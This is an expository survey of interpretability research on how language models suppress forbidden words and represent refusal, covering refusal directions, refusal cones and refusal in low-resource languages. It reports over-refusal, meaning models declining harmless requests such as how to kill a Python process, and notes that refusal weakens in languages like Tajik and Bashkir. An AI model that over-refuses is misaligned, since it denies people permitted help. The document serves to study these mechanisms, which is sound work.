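A cleaner test reads the model's activations while it writes about something else. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told nine Claude models to write out a given sentence. One prompt also told the model to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and the other told it not to. Lindsey compared the activations on the sentence's tokens with a direction representing aquariums. Both prompts name the word and produce the same sentence, so neither the word's presence in the prompt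 nor the output text can explain a difference in the activations.

In all nine models, the concept was more active after "think" than after "don't think". In most of them, it was still more active than unrelated concepts even after "don't think". In newer models such as Claude Opus 4.1, the concept's activity returned to baseline by the last layer, where it could no longer affect the next word. Changing "I often think about aquariums" to "I don't often think about aquariums" made much less difference, or none, so the models were responding to the instruction and not merely to a negative word near the concept.

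*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) describes a similar experiment on a model that processes images as well as text. While the model wrote a fixed caption for a photograph, the instruction "imagine a X" activated the concept X in the later layers more than "do not think about a X" did, for 95 to 99 per cent of concepts.

These results support the weak claim and count against the strong one, but the comparison is demanding because "include" and "think about" both ask the model to use the concept. Comparing the ban with a passing remark about an aquarium would be a fairer test of whether the ban adds anything beyond naming the word. A ban could conceivably activate a concept more than a passing remark does.

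### Rebound compared with what?

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) report in *Don't Think of the White Bear* that models become more likely to produce a word after being told not to mention it. They built ReboundBench, a set of 5,000 prompts that each give a topic, forbid a word and then continue with up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. This text is related to the topic (semantic), grammatical but nearly empty of content (syntactic), or a restatement of the surrounding text (repetition). They tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B.

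Their measure of rebound is

Δ = log₂ p(word after this much text) − average log₂ p(word after the longest texts).

Both terms in Δ come from prompts that contain the ban, so a positive Δ means the word is more likely soon after the instruction than long after it. Almost any word would show this pattern, since language models tend to repeat recent words. Showing that the ban backfired would require comparing the prompt with one that had no ban. Mann and colleagues define a second score that makes this comparison, but their main rebound results use Δ.

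By that measure, eight of the models showed clear rebound immediately after the instruction. GPT-OSS-20B showed almost none, and its score was negative with repeated text. Summed over all distractor lengths, rebound was largest with semantic distractors in five of the nine models and smallest with repetition in six. Mann and colleagues also write that longer distractors intensify rebound, but this is hard to reconcile with their figures. In the eight models, rebound fell to half its peak within the first quarter of the range of distractor lengths, as one would expect if the effect of a recent word were wearing off. At least five of the nine models are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

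To find which attention heads affect the forbidden word's score, Mann and colleagues disabled the heads of Llama 3 8B Instruct one at a time and recorded how the score changed. Heads in layers 0 to 7 tended to suppress the word. The heads that suppressed it most strongly were in about layers 8 to 13, and those that amplified it most strongly were in layers 12 to 17, both in the middle of the network. Typically 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80 per cent of the effect. Mann and colleagues interpret this pattern as early suppression that later heads partly undo. The amplifying heads could also be ordinary copying heads that would promote any recent word, forbidden or not.

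In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave one-word answers to 2,500 prompts such as "The capital of France is", with and without an instruction not to use the expected answer. When the forbidden word had a probability below 0.2 without the ban, 5 per cent of answers broke the ban. When its probability was at least 0.8, 44 per cent did. Similarly, adding "not" to a prompt often fails to change an answer that the model is confident in.

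The ban raised the word's probability on about 16 per cent of the prompts. This happened on 27 per cent of the prompts where the model went on to break the ban, and on 13 per cent of those where it complied.

The average effect of a ban depends on how likely the word was initially. Among the 1,004 prompts where the word's probability started below 0.2, the ban lowered it by 0.02 in the 942 successes and raised it by 0.41 in the 62 failures, so on average it barely changed. Among the 903 prompts where the probability started at 0.8 or above, the ban lowered it by 0.90 in successes and 0.19 in failures, or about 0.56 overall. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a probability near zero has little room to fall. Still, the results suggest that forbidding a word the model was unlikely to use has little benefit and a small risk of making the word more likely.

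The task is hard because obeying the ban means giving a worse answer than the obvious one. A banned word is much easier to avoid in a long essay.

### Components that suppress and components that promote

Rana also compared what happens inside Qwen when it obeys and when it fails. The forbidden word did not show up in the logit lens until layer 22 of 28. From there, MLP blocks raised the word's score and attention slightly lowered it. In the last layer, on the prompts where the word had been most likely, the MLP block added 12.4 to its score in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes.

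Patching confirmed that these layers carry the ban's effect. When Rana replaced the last-layer activation at the point of answering with the one from the prompt without a ban, the forbidden word's probability rose by 0.38 in successes. In failures, the same kind of replacement lowered it by up to 0.15, so the ban had pushed the model towards the word in those cases.

The model attended more to "Paris" than to "Do not" in 90 per cent of failures, but also in 93 per cent of successes. This imbalance therefore does not explain the failures, although it is a popular explanation.

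A model can suppress a forbidden word by attending to it. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) had Llama-2-7b-chat complete sentences such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" while forbidding either "California" or an irrelevant word. Forbidding the correct answer cut its odds more than a thousandfold compared with forbidding an irrelevant word. Both prompts contain a ban, so the difference comes from which word is banned.

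The researchers split the activation that determines the answer into 1,057 parts: the starting embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP blocks. They then copied parts from the run that forbade "California" into the run that didn't, starting with the most suppressive. Reproducing the full suppression took 35 parts (28 heads and 7 MLP blocks), and larger versions of Llama-2 needed about the same number. The ten most important heads directed 19.6 per cent of their attention to the forbidden word, compared with 0.9 per cent for the remaining heads.

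Ramnauth and Scassellati found that, overall, Llama-3.1-8B attended slightly less to a forbidden concept than to one it had to include. But some heads attended more to the forbidden concept, and the largest increase was 0.068, in head 4 of layer 14. They suggest that such heads help to sustain or monitor the forbidden concept. The heads could equally be suppressing it, and only an intervention could distinguish between these explanations.

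Some components of Llama-2 instead raised the score of the forbidden word. Wang and colleagues call them "Waluigi components", after a conjecture that training a model towards a trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. The name overstates what the experiment showed, because the suppressors easily outweighed these components, which may only keep an already tiny probability from getting smaller. Wang and colleagues also found them while the model followed a ban in its prompt, so the components are not evidence about what training does.

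The suppressing heads rely on crude cues and can suppress a word that the prompt mentions but does not forbid. When the forbidden word was "floor", Llama-2 correctly answered "California" with a probability of 96.3 per cent. Wang and colleagues then described the assistant as "from California" in the instructions, and the probability fell to 17.7 per cent, lower than that of "San Francisco". The heads had attended to "California" and suppressed it. Mentioning the word made the model less likely to say it, which is the reverse of the white bear effect.

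### Copying a failed move

When an AI agent's action fails, the software around it usually adds the action and an error message to the transcript and asks for another attempt. Like a ban, this feedback names something the model should avoid, although it doesn't forbid it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, tested whether such feedback makes the model more likely to repeat the failed move in Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello.

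The design separates the effect of naming the move from the effect of the error message. In one version, a neutral reply, "Move received", follows the move. Any increase in the move's probability compared with a transcript that doesn't contain it counts as copying. In the other version, an error message replaces the neutral reply, and the further change in the move's probability counts as the effect of the error's meaning. Gumaan measured both effects in nats per token, where an increase of 0.49 multiplies a token's probability by about 1.6.

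| OLMo 2 1B after | Copying | Meaning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | +0.49 | +0.03 | +0.52 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.42 |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | −0.23 | +0.35 | +0.12 |

In the base model, the failed move became more likely almost entirely because it appeared in the text. The report of failure should have made it less likely but had practically no effect. Preference tuning removed most of the total increase, and what remained was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The increase shrank because the move's appearance in the text now made it less likely. The effect of the failure report got worse, so after tuning an error message made the failed move more likely than a neutral reply did. These results come from one small model with one training recipe, and Gumaan doesn't claim that preference tuning would do the same elsewhere.

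The model would not have chosen most of these failed moves. In Gumaan's tests of eight small post-trained models, the direction of the effect depended on how likely the move had been. For moves with a probability below 1 per cent, the failed move was never the models' top choice before the record, but it was 22 per cent of the time afterwards. For moves above 30 per cent, repetition fell from 91 to 38 per cent. Rana found a similar pattern with forbidden words. Naming a word helped to suppress it when it was likely, but could make it more likely when it was not. In both cases, mentioning the word or move in the text seems to shift its probability towards a middling level.

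Adding "do not repeat" to the instructions changed the failed move's log-probability by only 0.03 in the three models tested, the largest with about half a billion parameters. Describing the error without quoting the move worked better, removing 76 per cent of the average increase across the eight models. But it was less effective than the full record at stopping the models from repeating moves they already favoured.

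### Training models to obey a ban

A chatbot for applicants to British universities might be told not to discuss American ones. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) use the term "pink elephant problem" for the task of avoiding one topic and discussing an alternative instead. They wanted a model that could follow such a ban on any topic a user names, without retraining for each one.

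A language model wrote 162,000 conversations in which a chatbot ends up mentioning the forbidden topic. It then criticised the last reply in each conversation and rewrote it without the mention. OpenHermes, a model derived from Llama 2, was trained on these pairs of replies with direct preference optimisation (DPO) to prefer the rewritten one. The test conversations used topics that did not appear in training.

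| Model | Mentions topic, no ban (%) | Mentions topic, ban (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33 | 36 |
| OpenHermes 7B, trained | 34 | 17 |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34 | 34 |
| OpenHermes 13B, trained | 34 | 15 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33 | 25 |
| GPT-4 | 33 | 13 |

Before this training, the ban had no effect on the larger OpenHermes model and slightly increased mentions in the smaller one, which is weak evidence that bans can backfire. After training, the same instruction roughly halved mentions. Without a ban, the models mentioned the topics as often as before, so they had learned to follow the instruction rather than simply to avoid these topics. This differs from refusals learned in training, which need no ban in the prompt.

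Models tested in 2026 follow simple bans much more reliably. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, writing tasks with one to twelve constraints. When the only constraint was to avoid a particular word, the models succeeded 98 per cent of the time. Their average success rate on this constraint across all task sizes was 90 per cent, the highest of the 36 constraint types. They avoided a particular letter only 47 per cent of the time, even when that was the only constraint, but this probably has more to do with spelling than with prohibition.

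Models still struggle to follow a long list of rules. With eight constraints, the models satisfied each one about 41 per cent of the time and all eight only 5.7 per cent of the time. Failures were nearly independent of one another, so the low rate for all eight seems to come from many small chances of error adding up rather than from bans interfering with other instructions.

*One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports compliance above 90 per cent for most bans on a word, a punctuation mark or a type of formatting, but the compliant answers were less helpful. Following a ban can evidently make the rest of an answer worse.

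High compliance with a ban on a word is only impressive if the model would otherwise have used the word. The game of Taboo makes this likely, because players must describe a target word without using the words most closely associated with it. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 194 Italian Taboo cards. Gemma 3 4B produced a valid description for 34 per cent of the cards without a list of forbidden words, and for 91 per cent with the list in the prompt. Adding the list raised GPT-OSS-20B from 25 to 72 per cent without written reasoning, and it reached 97 per cent when it could reason first. Any priming from naming the forbidden words was much weaker than the effect of the instruction to avoid them.

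Candussio and colleagues also tried to suppress the concepts without naming them. They found a sparse autoencoder feature for each forbidden word and steered Gemma away from those features as it wrote. With this steering, Gemma produced valid descriptions for only 56 per cent of the cards. The method was fairly crude, using one feature per word and a single layer, so a better intervention might do more. But including the forbidden words in the prompt worked much better for Gemma than this steering did.

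## Refusal directions and the recognition of harm

Assistants decline many requests that nothing in the prompt forbids. They usually refuse to help with credit-card fraud, for example, because post-training rewarded such refusals. They sometimes also decline harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, which researchers call over-refusal. Knowing whether a model represents "this request is harmful" separately from "decline this request" helps explain both cases.

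### Subtracting answered requests from refused ones

Researchers usually find a refusal direction, r, with the same difference-of-means method they use to find a negation direction. They average the activations near the end of the prompt for requests a model refuses, then subtract the same average for requests it answers.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, concluded that a single direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal, because the chat models they tested needed it to refuse harmful requests and refused harmless ones when the researchers added it.

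It is less clear what r represents. Nearly all the refused requests are harmful and nearly all the answered ones are harmless, so r could track harm, the decision to refuse, or a mixture of the two. Truth probes trained only on affirmative statements had the same problem, and the remedy is again to add cases where one property is present without the other. Here, those cases are harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

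If the two sets of requests come from different collections, they can also differ in ways unrelated to harm or refusal, such as length or phrasing. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, reduced this problem by building 64 pairs of requests that share a template. For example, "Write a tutorial on how to pick a lock on a front door" becomes a request for a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan. In Qwen3-4B, directions from matched pairs had a larger effect on how often the model declined than directions from separately collected prompts. The comparison somewhat favours the matched pairs, since the researchers built the test prompts the same way. The pairs for harm still differ in topic, which is hard to avoid when the harmful action is the topic.

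### Registering harm without declining

Chat software adds a few tokens to the prompt after the user's request to close the user's turn and signal that the assistant's reply comes next. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

At each position, the researchers found one cluster for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster was closer to the harmful requests that the model answered and the harmless requests that it refused.

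| Request | Closer cluster at the end of the request | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless, answered | Harmful, refused |

At the end of a request, a model's activations cluster by whether the request is harmful, regardless of whether the model then refuses. A few tokens later, they cluster by whether the model will refuse. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it, or represent it as harmless and still refuse.

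Zhao and colleagues defined a harmfulness direction as the difference between the harmful and harmless clusters at the end of the request. In slides on the same work, they reported that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so an overlap of 0.1 is small but probably not zero. However, the two directions come from different token positions, and a model could store the same information differently at each. On its own, the low cosine would not show that the model represents harm and refusal separately.

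Steering provides more evidence that the harmfulness and refusal directions are distinct. Adding either direction makes the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a request about making a cake, the answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

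The researchers conclude that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of the request and the refusal direction does not. The first claim is convincing, because the same direction produces apologies and refusals in one setting and "Certainly" in the other, which is hard to explain if it merely promotes particular words. The second claim is weaker, because the refusal direction might promote the word "No". In the slides' example of a harmful request, about making a bomb, the unsteered answer is "Certainly" and the refusal direction changes it to "No". It is much more likely that the direction pushes the model towards words of refusal whatever the question than that it makes the model judge bombs harmless, which is what "No" would mean as a judgement. In the comments on their LessWrong post of the same title, the researchers largely accept this and describe the effect as shallower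 than a true decision to decline.

Zhao and colleagues used this separation to build Latent Guard, a classifier that relies on the harmfulness clusters and can flag a request even when the model is about to answer it. Using activations from Qwen2, it correctly classified 75 per cent of harmful requests wrapped in persuasive arguments, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to screen prompts. The harmfulness signal also stayed largely unchanged when the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests.

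Whether forbidden requests are stored close to permitted ones depends on the position in the prompt. At the end of the request, a harmful request lies near other harmful ones, even if the model will answer it. If the model will answer it, the same request lies near harmless ones by the end of the prompt, because the model is about to treat them alike. This closeness reflects the coming reply and doesn't mean that the model has confused the contents. The failure to refuse is more like the misread negations in some base models, where a probe could recover the truth but the model didn't use it in its answer.

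Models may not represent harmfulness as a single direction either. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did. *Harmfulness directions in olmo* similarly reports that subcategories of harm in the OLMo models occupy a shared, structured region without converging on one direction. It also warns that a direction can score well on held-out prompts of the same kind by picking up surface cues such as particular words.

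### A cone of refusal directions

Averaging two sets of prompts gives only one direction at each layer and token position, so it can't show whether other directions would work as well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead searched for directions by their effects. They started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent so that adding more of it would make a refusal steadily more likely. They also penalised side effects on answers to harmless requests.

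They then looked for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. Such a region takes the form of a cone:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0,

where b₁ to b_N are perpendicular vectors of length 1. With N = 1 this is the single direction of the original account. With N = 2 it is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular arrows. The weights cannot be negative, because subtracting a refusal direction would work against the others.

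Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it, and more of the samples worked poorly as the number of dimensions rose. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones. Five dimensions is very few in a space with thousands, so refusal can still be described as low-dimensional even if it isn't a single direction.

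It would be natural to assume that perpendicular directions act independently. If r · v = 0, then moving an activation x along v leaves its component along r alone:

r · (x + a·v) = r · x.

But this holds only at the layer where the change happens. Later layers are not linear, and in Gemma 2 2B, intervening on one of two perpendicular refusal directions changed how strongly the other appeared in those layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if intervening on either one leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at all the layers considered. They found several directions that nearly pass and still influence refusal, each weaker than the one before. Intervening on several at once had more effect than intervening on one, which suggests that they don't all act through the same mechanism.

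A search that selects directions by their effects might find some that the model doesn't normally use. Wollschläger and colleagues found input text that changes how far activations extend along one of the independent directions, so input can at least affect it, but they had to search for that text too. They also optimised every direction for the same example replies, and acknowledge that this may have limited how different the mechanisms could be.

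### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models refuse requests for many reasons besides danger. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories. Six concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crime and unqualified professional advice. Two cover requests the model can't fulfil, such as those that treat it as a person with a body. Another two cover incomplete or unanswerable requests, and the last covers harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. The researchers computed each direction from at least 32 prompts that call for refusal and an equal number of harmless ones.

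In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, though a few pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for the safety and policy categories were more similar to one another than to the rest.

Values around 0.5 may not indicate overlap, because the method could produce them without any. For all the categories except wrongly refused requests, Joad and colleagues subtracted the average for the same pool of harmless prompts. If the category averages and the harmless average were unrelated points, each equally far from all the others, any two categories would form an equilateral triangle with the harmless average. The two directions would then meet at 60 degrees, giving a cosine of exactly 0.5. The similarities show that the directions are different, but other evidence is needed to determine whether they share a refusal component.

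Joad and colleagues steered three models towards refusal. Half of their 200 test prompts were harmful requests and half were harmless. The model normally refuses half of each group, so the refusal rate without steering was 50 per cent for both. The table gives both rates after steering with seven of the directions.

| Direction from | Gemma 2 9B (harmful / harmless refused, %) | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
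|---|---|---|---|
| Requests treating the model as human | 100 / 97 | 88 / 85 | 96 / 100 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 |
| Unsupported requests | 98 / 97 | 92 / 90 | 97 / 100 |
| Hate speech | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Professional advice | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| General safety | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 94 / 97 |
| Wrongly refused requests | 98 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 96 / 100 |

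None of the directions made a model more selective. Any increase in refusals of harmful requests came with an increase in refusals of harmless ones. Most of these rates are so near the maximum that they could hardly differ, so their similarity in the table is less striking than it looks. Weaker steering is a better test. Under it, the directions for requests the model can't fulfil or understand took effect more gradually but showed the same trade-off. Not every refusal direction works on every model, since the one for incomplete requests had practically no effect on Qwen.

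The directions produced differently worded refusals. Steering with the direction derived from requests that treat the model as human produced reminders that it isn't human. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the safety directions produced remarks about harm or illegality.

To find out what the directions have in common, Joad and colleagues turned to sparse autoencoder features in Gemma and Llama. They ranked each feature by

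(share of refused harmful prompts on which it is active) − (share of answered harmless prompts on which it is active),

and kept the top ten for each category. A small core of features appeared in many categories, alongside a long tail specific to one or a few. Averaging a category's ten features gave a direction that also steered the models towards refusal, much more strongly than random features did. When the researchers rebuilt each category's direction from its top features, the result had a cosine of 0.85 to 0.97 with the original.

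This is better evidence of a shared component than the cosine similarities between categories. The labels on the shared features are less reliable. Another language model helped write them, and it labelled some of the same features as related to harm on one dataset and to the model's abilities on another. A feature that represents "about to decline" could easily receive both labels.

### How different directions can work as one control

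A simplified picture explains how directions 60 degrees apart can have the same effect. Suppose the later layers compute a refusal score

s = u · h

and the model declines whenever s exceeds a threshold. Adding a·d to the activation raises the score by a(u · d). Any direction with a positive component along u will therefore push the model towards refusal, and everything else about that direction is irrelevant to whether it refuses.

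Now let each category's direction be an equal mixture of a shared vector c and a vector s_i of its own, all perpendicular and of length 1:

d_i = (c + s_i) / √2.

Two such directions have a cosine of 0.5. If u is the shared vector c, adding one unit of any such direction raises the refusal score by 1/√2, or about 0.71. The parts that differ can affect other things, such as whether the refusal mentions the law or the model's lack of a body.

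Two directions can control the same score even when they are perpendicular. If u = (b₁ + b₂)/√2, then b₁ and b₂ each raise the score by 0.71 per unit. Every mixture of them with non-negative weights also raises it, and these mixtures form a two-dimensional cone.

The picture also explains the trade-off. Steering adds the same amount to every request's score, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold for all of them, so it cannot change which requests score higher than others. If a harmless question about killing a process scores higher than a politely worded request for help with fraud, steering will make the model refuse the harmless question first, whichever direction is used. To become more selective, the model would need a score that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

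Refusal in real models is more complicated. Wollschläger and colleagues found independent directions, which suggests there is more than one route to refusal. Other experiments by Joad and colleagues indicate that refusals of incomplete or unsupported requests rely partly on components outside the safety direction. So a shared control that can trigger every kind of refusal may not be their only cause.

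In models that write out their reasoning before replying, refusal can also depend on that reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes computing a refusal direction over the reasoning tokens as well as at the end of the prompt. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that refusal in these models depends on both the activations and the written reasoning, so text a model has already written can partly counteract a change to its activations.

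### Not knowing and not being allowed

When a model says "I can't help with that", it may lack the information or it may have been trained not to give it. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared these two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four prompts. The prompts in each set share a topic and a form, such as "How can I find the phone number for …?" One prompt asks about something fictional or otherwise unknowable, and another asks about a real but sensitive target. The other two are controls, each changed as little as possible from one of these prompts so that the model can properly answer it.

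The researchers used three chat models with seven to nine billion parameters and a version of each with extra refusal training. Each set of prompts contained two that called for refusal and a control for each. The researchers kept a set only if all six models refused the first two prompts and answered both controls. Subtracting a model's representation of each control from its representation of the matching refusal prompt gave a knowledge-refusal direction and a safety-refusal direction. Because the two directions have separate controls, they avoid the equilateral-triangle problem, in which a shared control makes unrelated directions look similar.

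At the layer where they agreed most, the two directions had a cosine between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the model. Son and colleagues add that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between them, and take this as a sign that the shared part dominates. The second range follows from the first by trigonometry. For two unit vectors with cosine c, the component along the midline is

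√((1 + c)/2),

which gives 0.92 for c = 0.70 and 0.95 for c = 0.79. Two perpendicular directions would still score 0.71, so these figures sound more impressive than the cosines they come from. A cosine above 0.7 between carefully matched contrasts is still a large overlap.

Cosine similarity is symmetric, but probes may transfer better from one kind of refusal to the other than in reverse. Son and colleagues trained probes to separate refused prompts from their controls. The table gives the probes' accuracy in the three original chat models. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

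| Model | Knowledge probe on knowledge (%) | Safety probe on safety (%) | Safety probe on knowledge (%) | Knowledge probe on safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7 | 81.8 | 84.7 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96.2 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 58.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 58.6 |

The safety probes performed almost as well on knowledge refusals, but the knowledge probes' performance fell by more than 35 percentage points on safety refusals. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more heavily on the shared component, while knowledge refusals have a larger component of their own.

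The knowledge probes may simply detect invented names, which easily separate unanswerable prompts from answerable ones. That would explain why the probes are very accurate on their own material but fail elsewhere, since real but sensitive targets don't have invented names. Part of the gap might also come from the probes' thresholds, because accuracy falls if all the scores shift between the two kinds of prompt, even when the scores are in the right order.

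Son and colleagues describe refusal as a process in which the model first commits to refusing and later specifies the kind of refusal. The component specific to knowledge refusals, as measured at the final layer, is nearly absent through most of the network and emerges in the last few layers. When they applied the logit lens to those layers in one of the Llama models, the shared direction promoted words like "sorry" and suppressed "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separated words like "presently" from words like "illegal" and "privacy".

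This is a plausible account of how the reply takes shape, but the model can't form its reason for refusing only at the end, because it needs some basis for committing to a refusal. The gap between the two kinds of probe also appears from early layers onwards. Together with Zhao and colleagues' results, this makes it more likely that the model first detects a problem with the request, then moves towards refusing, and then selects the words that explain why.

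Itai and colleagues found much less overlap. Besides the harmful requests, they built matched pairs in which one question was ambiguous or asked about something fictional. In Qwen3-4B, the most effective directions for ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm had cosine similarities between 0.09 and 0.19. Steering with the harm direction or the missing-knowledge direction still changed how often the model declined all three kinds of prompt, while the ambiguity direction affected only ambiguous and unknowable questions. When asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, Qwen gave a confident wrong answer, but after steering it asked which bill the user meant.

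The gap between 0.19 and 0.70 is probably due in large part to the choice of prompts. Son and colleagues kept only prompts that every model refused, so their directions contain a decision to decline. Itai and colleagues contrasted prompts that a model should decline with prompts it should answer, regardless of what Qwen actually did, and Qwen tried to answer many of the ambiguous and unknowable ones. Their directions may therefore mostly reflect the reason for refusing rather than the refusal itself. They also took the three directions from slightly different layers, which tends to lower cosine similarities.

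A model can evidently detect a reason to decline without connecting it to a refusal, even when the request is harmless. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) examines mathematical and programming questions that have no valid answer, in models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The models' activations carry a signal that the question is unanswerable, and steering along it changes whether they point this out. But the signal has low cosine similarity with the direction for safety refusals, and the models often answer anyway. The similarity is already low at the end of pretraining.

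### Refusal in other languages

Most safety training data is in English, so other languages are a good test of whether refusal depends on particular words. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 languages and computed refusal directions from several of them. The directions were roughly parallel, and a direction computed from English, German, Chinese or Thai could control refusal in the other languages. The translation experiments by Nguyen and colleagues showed that negation directions also carry over between languages.

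The models were less safe in some languages than in others, even though their refusal directions were parallel across languages. Their representations of harmful and harmless prompts were often closer together outside English, and the three models with reported baseline rates answered more than half of the harmful requests in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction is universal across languages in which a model reliably refuses, and that poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts weakens the signal that should trigger a refusal.

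Yoruba was their only clear example of a language with few digital resources. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, and tested Qwen2.5 14B. She measured separation with a silhouette score. For each prompt, this takes the average distance a to prompts of its own kind and the average distance b to prompts of the other kind, and computes

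(b − a) / max(a, b).

A score of 1 means complete separation, and 0 means that the two groups overlap entirely.

| Language | Separation of harmful and harmless | Harmful requests not refused (%) | Not refused after adding the English direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 4.9 | – |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7 | 1 |
| Yoruba | 0.085 | 61.5 | – |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0 | 43 |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9 | 41 |

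The model refuses harmful requests less often in languages where they are less separated from harmless ones, except that the two lowest languages, Tajik and Bashkir, are in reverse order. Even in English, where the model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests, the separation score is modest, meaning that the two kinds of request are fairly close together by overall distance. This is another reason not to infer from closeness that the model confuses them.

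The third column probably overstates how often the model gives real help. It counts every reply that isn't a refusal as compliance, including muddled answers in languages the model barely handles. Ivanova also relied on machine translation, which she could check only through related languages, and her check was weakest for Bashkir.

The Belarusian refusal direction was close to the English one and also worked in the other languages. The directions from Tajik and Bashkir had little or no reliable effect, even in their own languages, perhaps because the model hardly ever refused in those languages, which left few refusals to average. At the layer Ivanova used for English, the Bashkir direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the English one. The two were more similar in later layers, so part of the mismatch may be due to the choice of layer.

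Yet adding the English direction more than halved the unrefused requests in both Tajik and Bashkir. This would make sense if the model has a single refusal mechanism but recognises harm poorly in these languages, because the English direction would trigger that mechanism directly. It is harder to explain if transfer depends on the directions being similar. The 41 to 43 per cent still unrefused suggests that the mechanism is also less effective in these languages.

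### Refusing and the word "not"

No published study appears to have compared a refusal direction with the direction for linguistic negation, though the two might overlap, since denying a claim and declining a request are both negative answers. Researchers have compared refusal directions with directions for harmfulness, ambiguity, missing knowledge and a model's character. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, reports that the refusal direction's cosine with one persona direction was −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model. With a general "assistant" direction, the cosines were −0.12 and −0.06 respectively. Cosines for random directions stayed within 0.05 of zero.

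The closest thing to evidence that the refusal direction represents negation is that Zhao and colleagues' refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No". Some overlap with negative words is expected, since refusals often contain phrases like "I cannot" and "I'm unable to". But a direction that makes "No" a more likely answer does not necessarily mark a statement as denied. The sentence "We will not finish the chapter tonight" is negated but doesn't refuse a request, and "Sorry, that's against my guidelines" is a refusal that doesn't use "not".

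Nguyen and colleagues computed the negation direction at the negated word inside a sentence, whereas researchers usually compute refusal directions at the end of a prompt. A low cosine between the two directions might reflect only this difference in position. Steering would be more informative. Researchers could add the refusal direction while the model translates "We will finish the chapter tonight" and see whether a "not" appears, then add the negation direction while the model answers a harmless request and see whether it declines. If the refusal direction put "not" into translations, refusal would have a real connection with negation, but if it produced apologies instead of translations, the two would share little beyond vocabulary.

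## What training against a behaviour changes inside a model

Training a model not to write insults may remove its ability to write them, or it may leave the ability in place and make the model use it rarely. The first is a change in capability, meaning what the model can produce under some conditions, and the second is a change in disposition, meaning what it tends to produce. Ordinary replies don't show which change occurred, because they are polite in both cases.

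Training may remove the network components that produced the insults, or it may leave them in place and route the computation around them, which researchers call a bypass.

### What preference training asks for

For a prompt x with a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] ).

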